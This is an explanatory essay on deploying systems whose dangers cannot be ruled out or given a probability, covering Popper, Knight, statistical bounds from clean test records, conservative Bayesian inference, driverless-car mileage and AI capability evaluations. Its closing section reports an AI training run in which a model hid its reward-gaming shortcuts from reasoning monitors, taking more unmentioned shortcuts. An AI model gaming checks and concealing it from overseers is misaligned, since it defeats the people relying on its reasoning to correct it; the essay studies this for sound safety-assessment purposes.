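# Whether to deploy a system when a danger can be neither ruled out nor given a probability, and no failure has yet been seen

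## What makes a risk unfalsifiable, and what exactly has to be decided?

Anyone responsible for a new technology must decide whether to deploy it, hold it back, or deploy it in part, say to a few users or with a person standing by to take over. Past failures usually guide the choice. A carmaker, for example, has figures on how often brake lines leak. But sometimes a serious failure is conceivable, no test could exclude it, experts cannot agree on a probability, and the only evidence is that it has not happened so far. Designers of nuclear reactors and flight-control software have faced this problem, and so have physicists planning particle colliders. In the philosophy of science, a claim is "unfalsifiable" if no possible observation could contradict it. The claim that such a danger exists is often close to unfalsifiable.

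A *demand* is one occasion on which the system must work, such as a trip, a flight or a request. The *failure probability* is the chance that the system fails on one demand. The *hazard hypothesis* is the claim that the system contains the feared failure mode. A *clean record* is a period of testing or use in which nobody observed a failure of the feared kind, though one may have occurred unnoticed.

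### Popper's asymmetry

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1959) described some statements as "unilaterally decidable", meaning that experience can settle them in only one direction. One white raven refutes "all ravens are black", but no number of black ravens can prove it, because the claim covers every raven, anywhere and at any time, and nobody can search the whole world. A white raven also proves "there are white ravens", a statement that no number of black ravens can refute.

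The raven example also applies to machines. One dangerous failure would refute "this system never fails" and verify "this system has a dangerous failure mode", but no finite run of successes can verify the first claim or refute the second. So only an accident could settle the argument for good. Both claims can be true of the same system, because it may have a failure mode but never meet the conditions that trigger it. Even a whole working life without failure would therefore not refute the second claim.

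The bare possibility of a hidden failure is not enough reason to hold a system back, because the same reasoning would hold back every system forever. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, the computer security researcher Cormac Herley (2016) points out that experience can verify the claim that an event will occur, but can never falsify it unless someone specifies an interval. Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which does not refute the warning that somebody will guess it. The same holds for every warning of this form. A new attack, or a merely imagined one, can therefore be used to justify a precaution that no possible observation could later justify removing. Precautions pile up, and the only way to rank them is to compare their assumptions.

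Some hazard hypotheses can be refuted. Popper explained in a later note that a "there is" claim can't be refuted when it has no bound. Nobody can refute "the pump will fail", because the failure could always come later, but "the pump will fail within a year" is refuted if the pump is still working when the year ends. A theory can also help by telling people what to look for. Chemists searched in vain for element 72, hafnium, until the physicist Niels Bohr predicted several of its properties. Similarly, a tester can't do anything with "something in the controller is wrong", but can quickly check whether "the controller freezes when two sensors disagree". And if a device has only two hundred possible settings and behaves the same way each time, someone can try them all.

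Claiming only that the failure probability is below some small number helps in practice, though not in strict logic. Popper considered a coin that lands on the same side over and over. Everyone would stop believing that it is fair, yet a fair coin can produce any finite run, so the run does not contradict the belief. Scientists decide to treat very improbable events as if a theory had prohibited them, which Popper called "practical falsification". Somebody has to choose where "very improbable" begins, and statistical bounds on failure probabilities depend on such a choice.

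### Four reasons why testing may not settle the matter

**The failure is too rare to appear in any practical test.** Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA calculated how long such testing would take for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system that just meets a requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the expected wait for a single failure is 114 years, and one failure is too few for a decent estimate. A requirement this strict can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours still leaves roughly a 10% chance of at least one in a fleet of 1,000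 aircraft over 30 years.

This obstacle is mostly a matter of money and time. By Butler and Finelli's figures, fast testing could cut the expected wait to 1.32 years if a system received one input a day in service and a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second. They doubt that real control systems can be tested this fast, because slow systems usually take longer over each input and someone must also check the answers. In *Science and Trans-Science*, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg described the same obstacle in biology. It would take about 8 billion mice to detect by direct experiment, with 95% confidence, whether a dose of 150 millirems raises their mutation rate by half a percent. Weinberg used "trans-scientific" for questions like this, which can be asked of science but which science cannot answer.

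A letter to the journal Minerva, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that this mixes questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The objection is fair. Enough mice would settle, to any reasonable standard, whether the effect is larger than half a percent, but no finite number will settle whether it is exactly zero, as Weinberg himself observed. People who ask for proof of safety often switch from one question to the other.

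**The triggering conditions have not arisen.** Unlike a bridge, which gives some warning as the load rises, software mostly fails without warning. Littlewood and Strigini write that its failures come from "specific, non-obvious combinations of events", not from too much of a stress that an engineer could measure and increase. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also insist that a product's reliability depends on its environment. A million demands of one sort may therefore reveal very little about how it will handle another sort.

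Where engineers can list the conditions and create them, the limit is again practical. Sometimes they can't create them before deployment, for example when the condition is full-scale use itself, or old age. Weinberg mentions dams and large reactors, which may stay in service for a century and for which nobody builds a full-size prototype. The hypothesis can then be tested only by deploying. It becomes unfalsifiable in principle only when its defender won't say what the conditions are, and responds to each test that finds no failure by saying that the conditions must be different ones.

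**The failure happens and nobody recognises it.** Everything so far assumes that people will recognise a failure when they see one. Herley states this assumption openly and adds that without it all statements about outcomes become unfalsifiable. In practice the assumption is often wrong. A wrong dose recommendation or a slow leak of data may leave no mark that anyone connects with its cause. An independent check, such as a second measurement or an audit of a sample of cases, can usually solve this problem, but the check may be faulty too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes the resulting regress. Researchers who suspect an observation can test it with a further hypothesis, but that hypothesis is open to doubt in the same way, so they have to stop testing at some point. If the hazard hypothesis is that the failure will escape every check anyone could devise, no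 observation can count for or against it, which is a reason to ask its proponent for some other kind of argument.

**The failure would destroy those who could record it.** If a catastrophe would kill all observers, anyone still alive to check the record will find no past occurrence, however high the true rate. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) makes this point about vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light. Life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years does not seem to rule out that such collapses sterilise a typical region every 10,000 years and that our planet has been extremely lucky. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) extends the worry to the history of life on Earth, where very destructive episodes make past records less informative.

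Here, counting years without a catastrophe cannot reveal the rate even in principle, however long we wait, but other evidence can. Tegmark and Bostrom argue that if catastrophes were frequent, nearly all civilisations would arise early in the history of the universe, before their region was hit. Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they derive, at 99.9% confidence, an upper limit of about one sterilising event per billion years. The limit covers natural catastrophes, and also collider accidents as long as cosmic rays produce equivalent collisions more often than the colliders do. They say it does not hold in general for disasters that become possible only with a new technology, such as engineered microorganisms.

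### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

When tests cannot settle whether a hazard is real, it may also be impossible to give it a probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) described two ways to find a probability. One can calculate it from the set-up, as with a fair die, or count cases, as with house fires. A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because the situation is too unusual to supply enough similar cases. Knight called uncertainty that can be measured "risk" and reserved "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot.

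Knight thought that people in the manufacturer's position form an estimate and also judge how far to trust it, but he denied that the resulting fraction has the standing of a measured frequency. He also admitted that the boundary is blurred, because nothing is wholly unique and anyone who defines similarity loosely enough can find a class of cases to count. Much disagreement about new systems is about which past cases are similar enough to count, rather than about arithmetic. One side applies the history of reactors to a new reactor because it is still a reactor, while the other says that the design is new and the history does not transfer.

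In Knight's account, calculable risk requires knowing every possible outcome and the probability of each. Ignorance is worse than uncertainty because the list of outcomes is itself incomplete. Weinberg found this problem in reactor safety, where analysts combine the failure rates of tested components into a figure for the whole plant, such as one catastrophic accident in ten million reactor-years. He distrusted such figures partly because they are so small that checking one would mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. He also objected that "there is no proof that every conceivable mode of failure has been identified", and analysing the listed failures more carefully does not account for any that were left out.

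### The decision in numbers

The people deciding about deployment have to choose an action while the hazard hypothesis remains open, not determine whether it is true. Suppose a system has handled 10,000 demands without a failure. From now on, each demand it handles successfully earns 1 unit, each failure loses 100,000 units, and holding the system back earns 0.

The *expected value* of an action is the average result, with each possible result weighted by its probability. Write *p* for the failure probability. One demand then has an expected value of

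(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 100,000 = 1 − 100,001*p*.

This equals zero when *p* is almost exactly 1 in 100,000, the *break-even probability*. If *p* is actually 1 in a million, deploying gains about 0.9 units per demand. If it is 1 in 10,000, deploying loses about 9 units. Partial deployment can change the break-even probability. For example, a supervisor who reduced the loss from a failure to 10,000 units would raise it to about 1 in 10,000. Serving fewer users makes the total gain or loss smaller but doesn't change the break-even probability.

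A *prior* is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, which here is the clean record. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the evidence. One calculates it by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and rescaling so that the results add up to 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that *p* is either 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000, and that demands are independent. The chance of 10,000 clean demands is 99% if *p* is 1 in a million and 37% if it is 1 in 10,000. Two people can calculate correctly from this same record and still reach opposite decisions because their priors differ. Someone who began with even odds now gives the higher value of *p* a 27% probability, expects to lose about 1.8 units per demand, and should hold. Someone who began by giving it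 10% now gives it 4%, expects to gain about half a unit per demand, and should deploy.

In this example, a prior settles the choice and averaging is a sensible way to decide. Under Knight's uncertainty it is doubtful that a prior can settle it, and some decision rules reject averaging. Two changes to the example make the choice harder. In the *terminal variant*, a failure ends everything, so there are no later demands over which to recover the loss, and there may be no survivors. In the *costly-hold variant*, holding is also dangerous, because the system would have prevented some other harm. If holding caused a loss of 9 units per demand instead of 0, the break-even probability would rise tenfold, to about 1 in 10,000. If nobody could say how much harm holding causes, the hazard of holding might be just as hard to falsify as the hazard of the system.

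## How much does a clean record show when the testing is fair?

In the numerical example, deploying is worthwhile only if the failure probability is below 1 in 100,000, and the system has handled 10,000 demands without a failure. This section assumes that the testing was as fair as possible. The testers drew demands at random, with the same frequencies as in real use. The result of one demand had no effect on the next, the system did not change, and somebody would have noticed any failure. If the record is too weak under these conditions, it is unlikely to be stronger in real tests, which often don't meet them.

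### The rule of three

A system with failure probability *p* handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent demands with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. Somebody has to decide how much surprise is too much, and the usual choice is 5%. The largest value of *p* that passes this standard solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability after *n* clean demands, is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

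Ten thousand clean demands therefore give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure probability, thirty times the break-even probability. A system that failed that often would lose about 29 units per demand. The testers would need about 300,000 clean demands to bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000, or about 460,000 if they used a 1% significance level instead of 5%.

The bound means that a system with a higher *p* would have failed at least once in 95% or more of such tests, not that there is a 95% probability that *p* is below the bound. A perfect system with the same record gets the same bound. Testing on 10,000 demands is also a weak test here, because a system exactly at break-even would pass without a failure 90% of the time.

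A longer test catches more bad systems but also rejects more good ones. If *p* is 1 in a million, the system is well worth deploying, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 demands. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system would need a failure probability of about 1 in 6 million, nearly sixty times better than break-even. A test's *power* is the chance that it clears a system worth deploying.

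The same arithmetic applies when developers test AI models for dangerous capabilities. In a 2026 conference paper, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi ask how many trials it takes to conclude that a model succeeds at a dangerous task less often than some threshold. They find that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability ran too few trials to support the thresholds their policy claims implied. Fifty trials in which the model never succeeds show only that it succeeds less than about 6% of the time, so if thousands of people try, many could still succeed.

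Testing for many capabilities at once requires more clean trials for each, because every test is another chance to clear a model wrongly. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that the paper works out, divides the 5% chance of error among the tests. With twenty capabilities and a threshold of 1 in 100, the number of clean trials needed for each rises from about 300 to about 600. Evaluators can reduce the number of trials by checking after each one whether the evidence already suffices. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculate that this cuts the average number of trials by up to 40% when the capability is absent.

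### Laplace's rule

Someone who wants to compare expected gains and losses needs a probability of failure on the next demand, and an upper bound is not that. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked one out in the eighteenth century by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the test. After *n* clean demands, Bayes' theorem gives each value a weight proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The weighted average of *p* is then

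∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For the example this is 1 in 10,002. That is ten times the break-even probability, so deploying would lose about 9 units per demand, and the figure would reach break-even only after about 100,000 clean demands.

Littlewood and Strigini derive a similar result for systems that run continuously. If an observer starts out comparably ignorant and sees a system run for some period without failure, there is an even chance that it will run for as long again without failing. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before there was an even chance of another billion.

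Giving equal weight to every value of *p* is a strong assumption, even though it looks neutral. Before any test, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 2 chance that the system will fail on its first demand, and it puts 99.999% of the prior probability on values above break-even. Few engineers would think this of a system that a competent team has put forward for deployment. The same problem arises when people read the rule-of-three bound as a probability. Under Laplace's prior there is almost exactly a 95% probability that *p* lies below that bound, so anyone who reads it this way has in effect adopted his prior.

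A more realistic prior helps only if it is already favourable. Littlewood and Strigini asked which priors would make a thousand hours of testing without failure enough to show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours. With one such prior, the observer already gave the system a 46% chance of lasting that long, and the test raised this to 50%. The other priors they tried started even closer to 50%. When the record is this short compared with the requirement, nearly all of the confidence has to come from other sources, such as an analysis of the design.

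### Conservative Bayesian inference

An engineer who has studied the design usually knows more than Laplace's prior reflects, but seldom enough to give a probability to every value of *p*. If the engineer picks a convenient curve that fits the few known facts, the curve adds assumptions that nobody has defended. With no failures in the data, those assumptions can determine the result.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this. The engineer asserts only a few things, and the calculation uses the prior consistent with them that gives the worst answer. The method comes from Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). They had seen an informal version in the early 1990s, during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. People seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident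 the protection software failed on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as the true figure.

The extra margin covers the doubt only if an engineer is nearly certain, not just fairly confident. Suppose the engineer is confident to degree 1 − *x* that *p*, the chance of failure on each demand, is at most *y*. Before any testing, the worst prior assigns the remaining probability, *x*, to a system that fails every time, so the chance of failure on the next demand is *x* + *y* − *xy*. To bring that chance down to 1 in 1,000 when *y* is 1 in 10,000, the engineer would have to be 99.91% confident.

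Early clean demands help a lot because they rule out a system that always fails. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an engineer is 99% confident that *p* is at most 1 in 2,000. The worst-case figure is about 1 in 95 before testing and about 1 in 1,750 after fifty clean demands. But it can never fall below 1 in 2,000, however long the record, because the engineer has claimed nothing about smaller values.

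It can fall further if the engineer gives some probability to the system having no faults, so that *p* is exactly 0. Bishop and colleagues think this claim is easier to defend than the claim that *p* is tiny but not 0, though it may sound bolder. If a design is very simple and formally verified, there is some chance that it has no faults. It is much harder to explain why a system too complex to be perfect should fail only once in a billion demands.

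Suppose an engineer is 90% confident that the system in the running example is faultless and says nothing about the other 10%. After 10,000 clean demands, that 10% adds the most danger if the failure probability it represents is about 1 in 10,000 per demand, which would produce roughly one failure on average in a test of this length. The clean record nearly rules out a much higher probability, while a much lower one remains plausible but adds almost nothing to the danger.

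The worst prior puts the whole 10% at that one value. The estimate for the next demand exceeds some figure *c* exactly when the prior average of (*p* − *c*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ is above zero. The 90% chance that the system is faultless contributes a fixed negative amount to this average. The other 10% contributes most when all of it sits at the expression's single peak, so moving any of it elsewhere makes the estimate less pessimistic.

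A system with *p* of about 1 in 10,000 has roughly a 35% chance of a clean record this long, so the engineer's 10% doubt falls to just under 4%. Multiplying that by 1 in 10,000 gives a failure probability of about 4 in a million, which is below break-even. Even in the worst case consistent with the engineer's beliefs, deploying gains about 0.6 units per demand. The engineer does not need to be confident that the system is perfect. If the engineer were 90% confident only that *p* is at most 1 in a million, the worst-case figure would be about 5 in a million.

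| Starting point | Figure for *p* after 10,000 clean demands | Clean demands needed to reach 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No prior, 95% upper bound | 300 in a million | 300,000 |
| Laplace's prior | 100 in a million | 100,000 |
| 10% confident it is faultless, worst case | 110 in a million | 110,000 |
| 50% confident it is faultless, worst case | 28 in a million | 28,000 |
| 90% confident it is faultless, worst case | 4 in a million | 4,000 |

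The threshold for deploying is about 77% prior confidence that the system is faultless. Someone above it should deploy even under the worst-case prior, while someone below it cannot justify deployment this way without more clean demands or more evidence for the design. This doesn't prove that the second person should hold, because the worst-case prior is deliberately harsher than anything that person believes. The two can agree on everything in the test report, so they should argue about the evidence for the design.

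These figures are for the next demand only. Bishop and colleagues warn that a prior which is worst for one question is generally not worst for another. In the terminal variant, where a single failure ends everything, what matters is the chance of any failure over the system's whole life. If the system has a million demands ahead of it, the worst-case prior puts the doubtful 10% at a failure probability of about 5 in a million per demand. That is low enough for the system to pass the test easily and high enough for it to fail almost certainly within a million demands. The clean record therefore lowers the worst-case chance of at least one failure only slightly, from 10% before the test to about 9.5%.

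Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for an assessor who divides the possible values of *p* into any number of ranges and states only the probability of each range. Earlier papers had mostly solved special cases. With Laplace's prior, 4,602 clean demands are enough for 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be clean. When Salako and Muhammad kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges and assumed the worst case within each, the requirement rose to between 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on where they drew the boundaries. Both calculations give the three ranges the same probabilities, so the difference comes entirely from how the prior spreads probability within each range, which an assessor could rarely defend.

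### When the safety argument is itself wrong

Prior confidence in a system usually rests on a safety argument, meaning a documented case built on design reviews, analysis and verification. Such arguments sometimes turn out to be mistaken. The Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant are the examples given by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), and they propose a simple way to allow for the possibility. Let *q*L be the failure probability that the argument claims, *p*L the probability that the argument is right, and *q*H the highest failure probability that anyone thinks plausible if it is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

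*p*L × *q*L + (1 − *p*L) × *q*H.

In their example, the claimed failure rate is one in a billion demands. The argument for that claim is 99% likely to be right, but if it is wrong, the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. The resulting bound is about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times worse than the claim, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. Strengthening the claim to one in a trillion would hardly change the bound, whereas halving the chance of a mistake in the argument would halve it. Checking the argument may therefore be far more useful than strengthening its conclusion.

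Clean operation lowers the worst-case bound slowly. If assessors have 80% confidence in a claim of 1 in 100,000, the bound falls to 1 in 10,000 only after about 1,000 demands without a failure. The bound also depends heavily on *p*L and *q*H, and assessors seldom have good data for either. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much.

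Laplace's reasoning applies to products as well as demands. If all *n* earlier products from the same development method met their requirements, and we know nothing else about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product will meet its requirements at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, the figure in the running example. Reaching 99% would take 98 successes out of 98, and few developers have built that many comparable products.

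Even the eight are open to dispute. The new product may differ from the old ones in a way that matters, and software engineers have no accepted measure of similarity. An earlier product that counts as a success may simply not have failed yet. Littlewood and Strigini thought that most development methods had little quantitative evidence behind them, and that the strong claims people made for them were mostly unjustified. Someone who starts at 90% in the running example needs a better reason than the developer's reputation.

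### When the required record is too long to collect

A web service may handle three hundred thousand demands without failure in an afternoon, while a spacecraft may take a lifetime. The stricter the requirement, the sooner testing becomes impractical. The waiting times that Butler and Finelli calculated are already too long for testing to show that flight software fails at most once in a billion ten-hour missions.

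Engineers who repair each fault as it appears and project the improvement forward face diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini show this with test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures are found early, so those that remain are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less.

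Butler and Finelli tried the projection on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to below 0.001 as the experimenters removed the first six faults. Flight software that receives ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 in 10¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued perfectly, reaching that level would mean removing 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. The estimates for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

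Driverless cars face a less extreme requirement. If each mile counts as a demand and each death as a failure, American drivers in 2013 had a failure probability of 1.09 in 100 million. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, uses the equation behind the rule of three to calculate that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, the distance would drop to about 64 million miles.

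Kalra and Paddock call 275 million miles a lower bound, because real cars will sometimes be involved in fatal crashes. If the cars' death rate is close to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. They conclude that developers could not prove the cars' safety by test-driving alone before releasing them.

The number of clean miles needed depends a good deal on the assessor's prior confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, redid the calculation with conservative Bayesian inference. Their assessor starts with some confidence that the cars are already a hundred times safer than human drivers, for instance because a simple, well-verified backup system can bring them to a stop. If that confidence is 90%, 69 million miles without a death are enough,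 but if it is 10%, the assessor needs 476 million.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had reported 271 million driverless miles by September 2026, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. That is nearly RAND's figure of 275 million, but RAND's figure is enough only if nobody has died. With one death, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 580 million. The comparison is also imperfect because RAND's benchmark averages over all American roads and vehicles, including motorcycles, while robotaxis work in a limited number of cities.

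The evidence is much better for less severe crashes because there are enough of them to count. Waymo reported 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, an 82% reduction, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies roughly 185 such crashes instead of more than 1,000. An independent study covering about 50 million miles also found a lower crash rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). This is the kind of risk that Knight thought one could measure. But applying these results to deaths requires assuming that whatever prevents the common crashes also prevents the rare, severe ones. That is plausible if the car prevents crashes by braking earlier,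 but much less so if the severe crashes come from a software fault unrelated to ordinary driving.

Developers keep updating a car's software, so the miles of a large fleet belong to many versions, and adding them together assumes that no update made the car more dangerous. Zhao and colleagues calculated what happens when an assessor is not quite sure of this. Suppose an old version has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed, because the assessor had strong grounds for believing the old version very safe but has only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse.

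Beyond a certain point, more clean miles by the old version count against the new one. In the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs, a very long clean record suggests that the old version was exceptionally good, and the main remaining worry is then the small doubt about whether the new version is as good. Real assessors will usually know more than this about an update, such as which parts of the program changed, and could use that knowledge to avoid such a harsh result. But they would have to state and defend it, which they don't have to do if they simply add up the miles.

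A similar reversal appears when an assessor doubts that the demands were independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allowed a 5% prior probability that successes come in clusters. In the most extreme form of clustering, whatever happens on the first demand happens on all the others. A system with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of a clean record, however long the test. As the clean record grew, worst-case confidence rose to a peak and then fell towards zero, because a very long run of successes was more likely under clustering than under independent demands with a small failure probability. The effect seems to depend on giving no prior probability to a faultless system. In preliminary results that gave it some, doubt about independence made much less difference.

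## When does a clean record show little or nothing?

The calculations so far assumed that testers drew demands at random from real use and that somebody would have noticed any failure. Few real records meet both conditions. When a clean record doesn't, its length is a poor guide to its value as evidence. A better guide is the *detection probability*, the chance that the failure mode, if present, would have shown up in the record so far.

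### How the detection probability changes the answer

Let *h* be the probability that someone gives the hazard hypothesis before seeing the record, and *d* the detection probability. A clean record can come about in two ways. Either the hazard is present and the testing missed it, which has probability *h*(1 − *d*), or the hazard is absent, which has probability 1 − *h*. (This ignores false alarms, so a system without the hazard always gets a clean record.) By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the hazard after a clean record is the missed-hazard case as a share of the total:

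*h*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*h*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *h*].

Suppose the system in the running example fails once in 10,000 demands if it has the hazard and once in a million if it doesn't, and that an assessor initially gives the hazard a 10% probability.

| Detection probability | Probability of the hazard after a clean record | Expected result of deploying, per demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001 | gain of 0.89 units |
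| 0.5 | 0.053 | gain of 0.38 units |
| 0.05 | 0.095 | loss of 0.05 units |
| 0 | 0.1 | loss of 0.09 units |

A clean record, however long, changes nothing if the detection probability is 0. The fair test of 10,000 demands had a detection probability of 63%, so passing it lowered this assessor's probability of danger from 10% to 4%.

Deploying breaks even here when the hazard has a probability of about 9%. For an assessor who starts at 10%, a clean record justifies deploying if the detection probability was above 10%. One who starts at 50% needs a detection probability of 90%. Both may have the same clean record of 10,000 demands, but neither can decide from that number alone.

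### When silence counts as evidence

If seeing a sign would make a hypothesis more probable, not seeing it must make the hypothesis less probable. The popular slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence" is therefore wrong if taken literally. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, explains in a passage quoted by Econlib, an economics website, that this follows because the prior is a weighted average of the two possible posteriors. In the table's row with a detection probability of 0.05, testing has a 0.5% chance of revealing the hazard, which would raise its probability to 1, and a 99.5% chance of producing a clean record, which would lower it to 0.095. The weighted average is 0.1, the assessor's prior.

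If a failure would alarm someone, the absence of one should reassure them at least slightly. How much it should reassure them depends on how likely the hazard was to cause a failure. Yudkowsky gives the example of gaps in the fossil record. Fossils form so rarely that a missing one is very weak evidence that the animal never existed.

What a clean record shows also depends on what would have happened without the hazard. In *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, the philosopher Elliott Sober argues that when hypotheses only make an observation more or less probable, the observation can favour one hypothesis over another but cannot confirm or disconfirm a hypothesis in isolation. Nor is a hypothesis improbable just because it made the observation very improbable. A fair lottery makes it very improbable that any particular person will win, yet a win doesn't show that somebody rigged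 the draw.

A clean record is no evidence of safety if a safe system would have been just as unlikely to produce it as a dangerous one. This can happen when the monitoring equipment raises so many false alarms that hardly any system passes, safe or not. People overlook this when they treat a pass as strong evidence of safety because a dangerous system would hardly ever have passed.

Sometimes a clean record is more likely if the hazard is present than if it is absent. Suppose burnt toast has an 80% chance of setting off a working smoke alarm at least once a year. A silent year then has a probability of 20% if the alarm works and 100% if it is dead. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the alarm was dead should raise that to 36% after a silent year. For the same reason, a large hospital that reports no medication errors for a year should probably check its reporting before concluding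 that its staff made none.

### Untried conditions and unnoticed failures

Suppose the system in the running example fails only in fog. Fog accounts for 1% of demands in service, and the system fails on 1 in 100 of those, so its overall failure probability is 1 in 10,000. A fair sample of 10,000 demands would include about a hundred foggy ones and have a detection probability of 63%. If the testers included only ten foggy demands, the detection probability would be about 10%. If they tested only on clear days, it would be 0. Each of these tests could produce the same report of 10,000 demands without a failure. The detection probability depends on how many demands could have triggered the failure, and nobody can count those without some idea of the trigger.

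*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other AI systems that act physically, describes several ways in which test conditions are easier for robots than real use. Laboratories and simulations usually limit the objects, the workspace, the length of the task and the contact with people. In real use, sensors degrade, messages arrive late and people behave unexpectedly. A simulation's results depend on how accurately it models the world, and physical tests cover a limited number of situations for a limited time. Short trials can also miss an early mistake that becomes apparent only once the robot has touched something or has few ways left to recover, so a thousand ten-minute trials may reveal little about a ten-hour shift.

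The survey also warns that a simple count of completed tasks mixes safe successes with those achieved through unsafe behaviour. A tray delivery counts as a success even if the robot nearly knocked somebody over on the way. Unnoticed failures like this also reduce the detection probability. If people recognise only one failure in ten, the detection probability of a fair test of 10,000 demands falls from 63% to about 10%.

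Testing ten times as long makes up for this if each failure has a separate chance of being recognised, but not if the same blind spot hides them all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the check cannot recognise this kind of failure. The detection probability then cannot exceed 90%, and an assessor who starts by giving the danger a 10% probability can never get below about 1.1%, however long the record grows. That is low enough to deploy in the running example, but it may not be in the terminal variant, where one failure ends everything.

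How much a clean record shows depends on what people observed. "Nobody reported a failure" is a much weaker statement than "an auditor checked a thousand randomly chosen results against an independent measurement and found them all correct", but both often appear in safety cases as "no failures".

### Systems that behave differently when tested

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cut emissions while the test lasted. Repeating the test would have produced the same good result every time, because its probability of detecting this hazard was 0. Only measurements outside the test could reveal the higher emissions.

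A record can also lose its value without anyone intending to deceive. If a factory pays a bonus for every month without an accident, some accidents will go unreported. Google found something similar in AI training. Developers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, partly to catch shortcuts such as satisfying an automatic check without doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

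According to the model's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. This was a small run and not part of any production model, so the figures may not carry over to larger runs. Still, anyone who judged the model only by its reasoning would have seen its record improve while its behaviour got worse.

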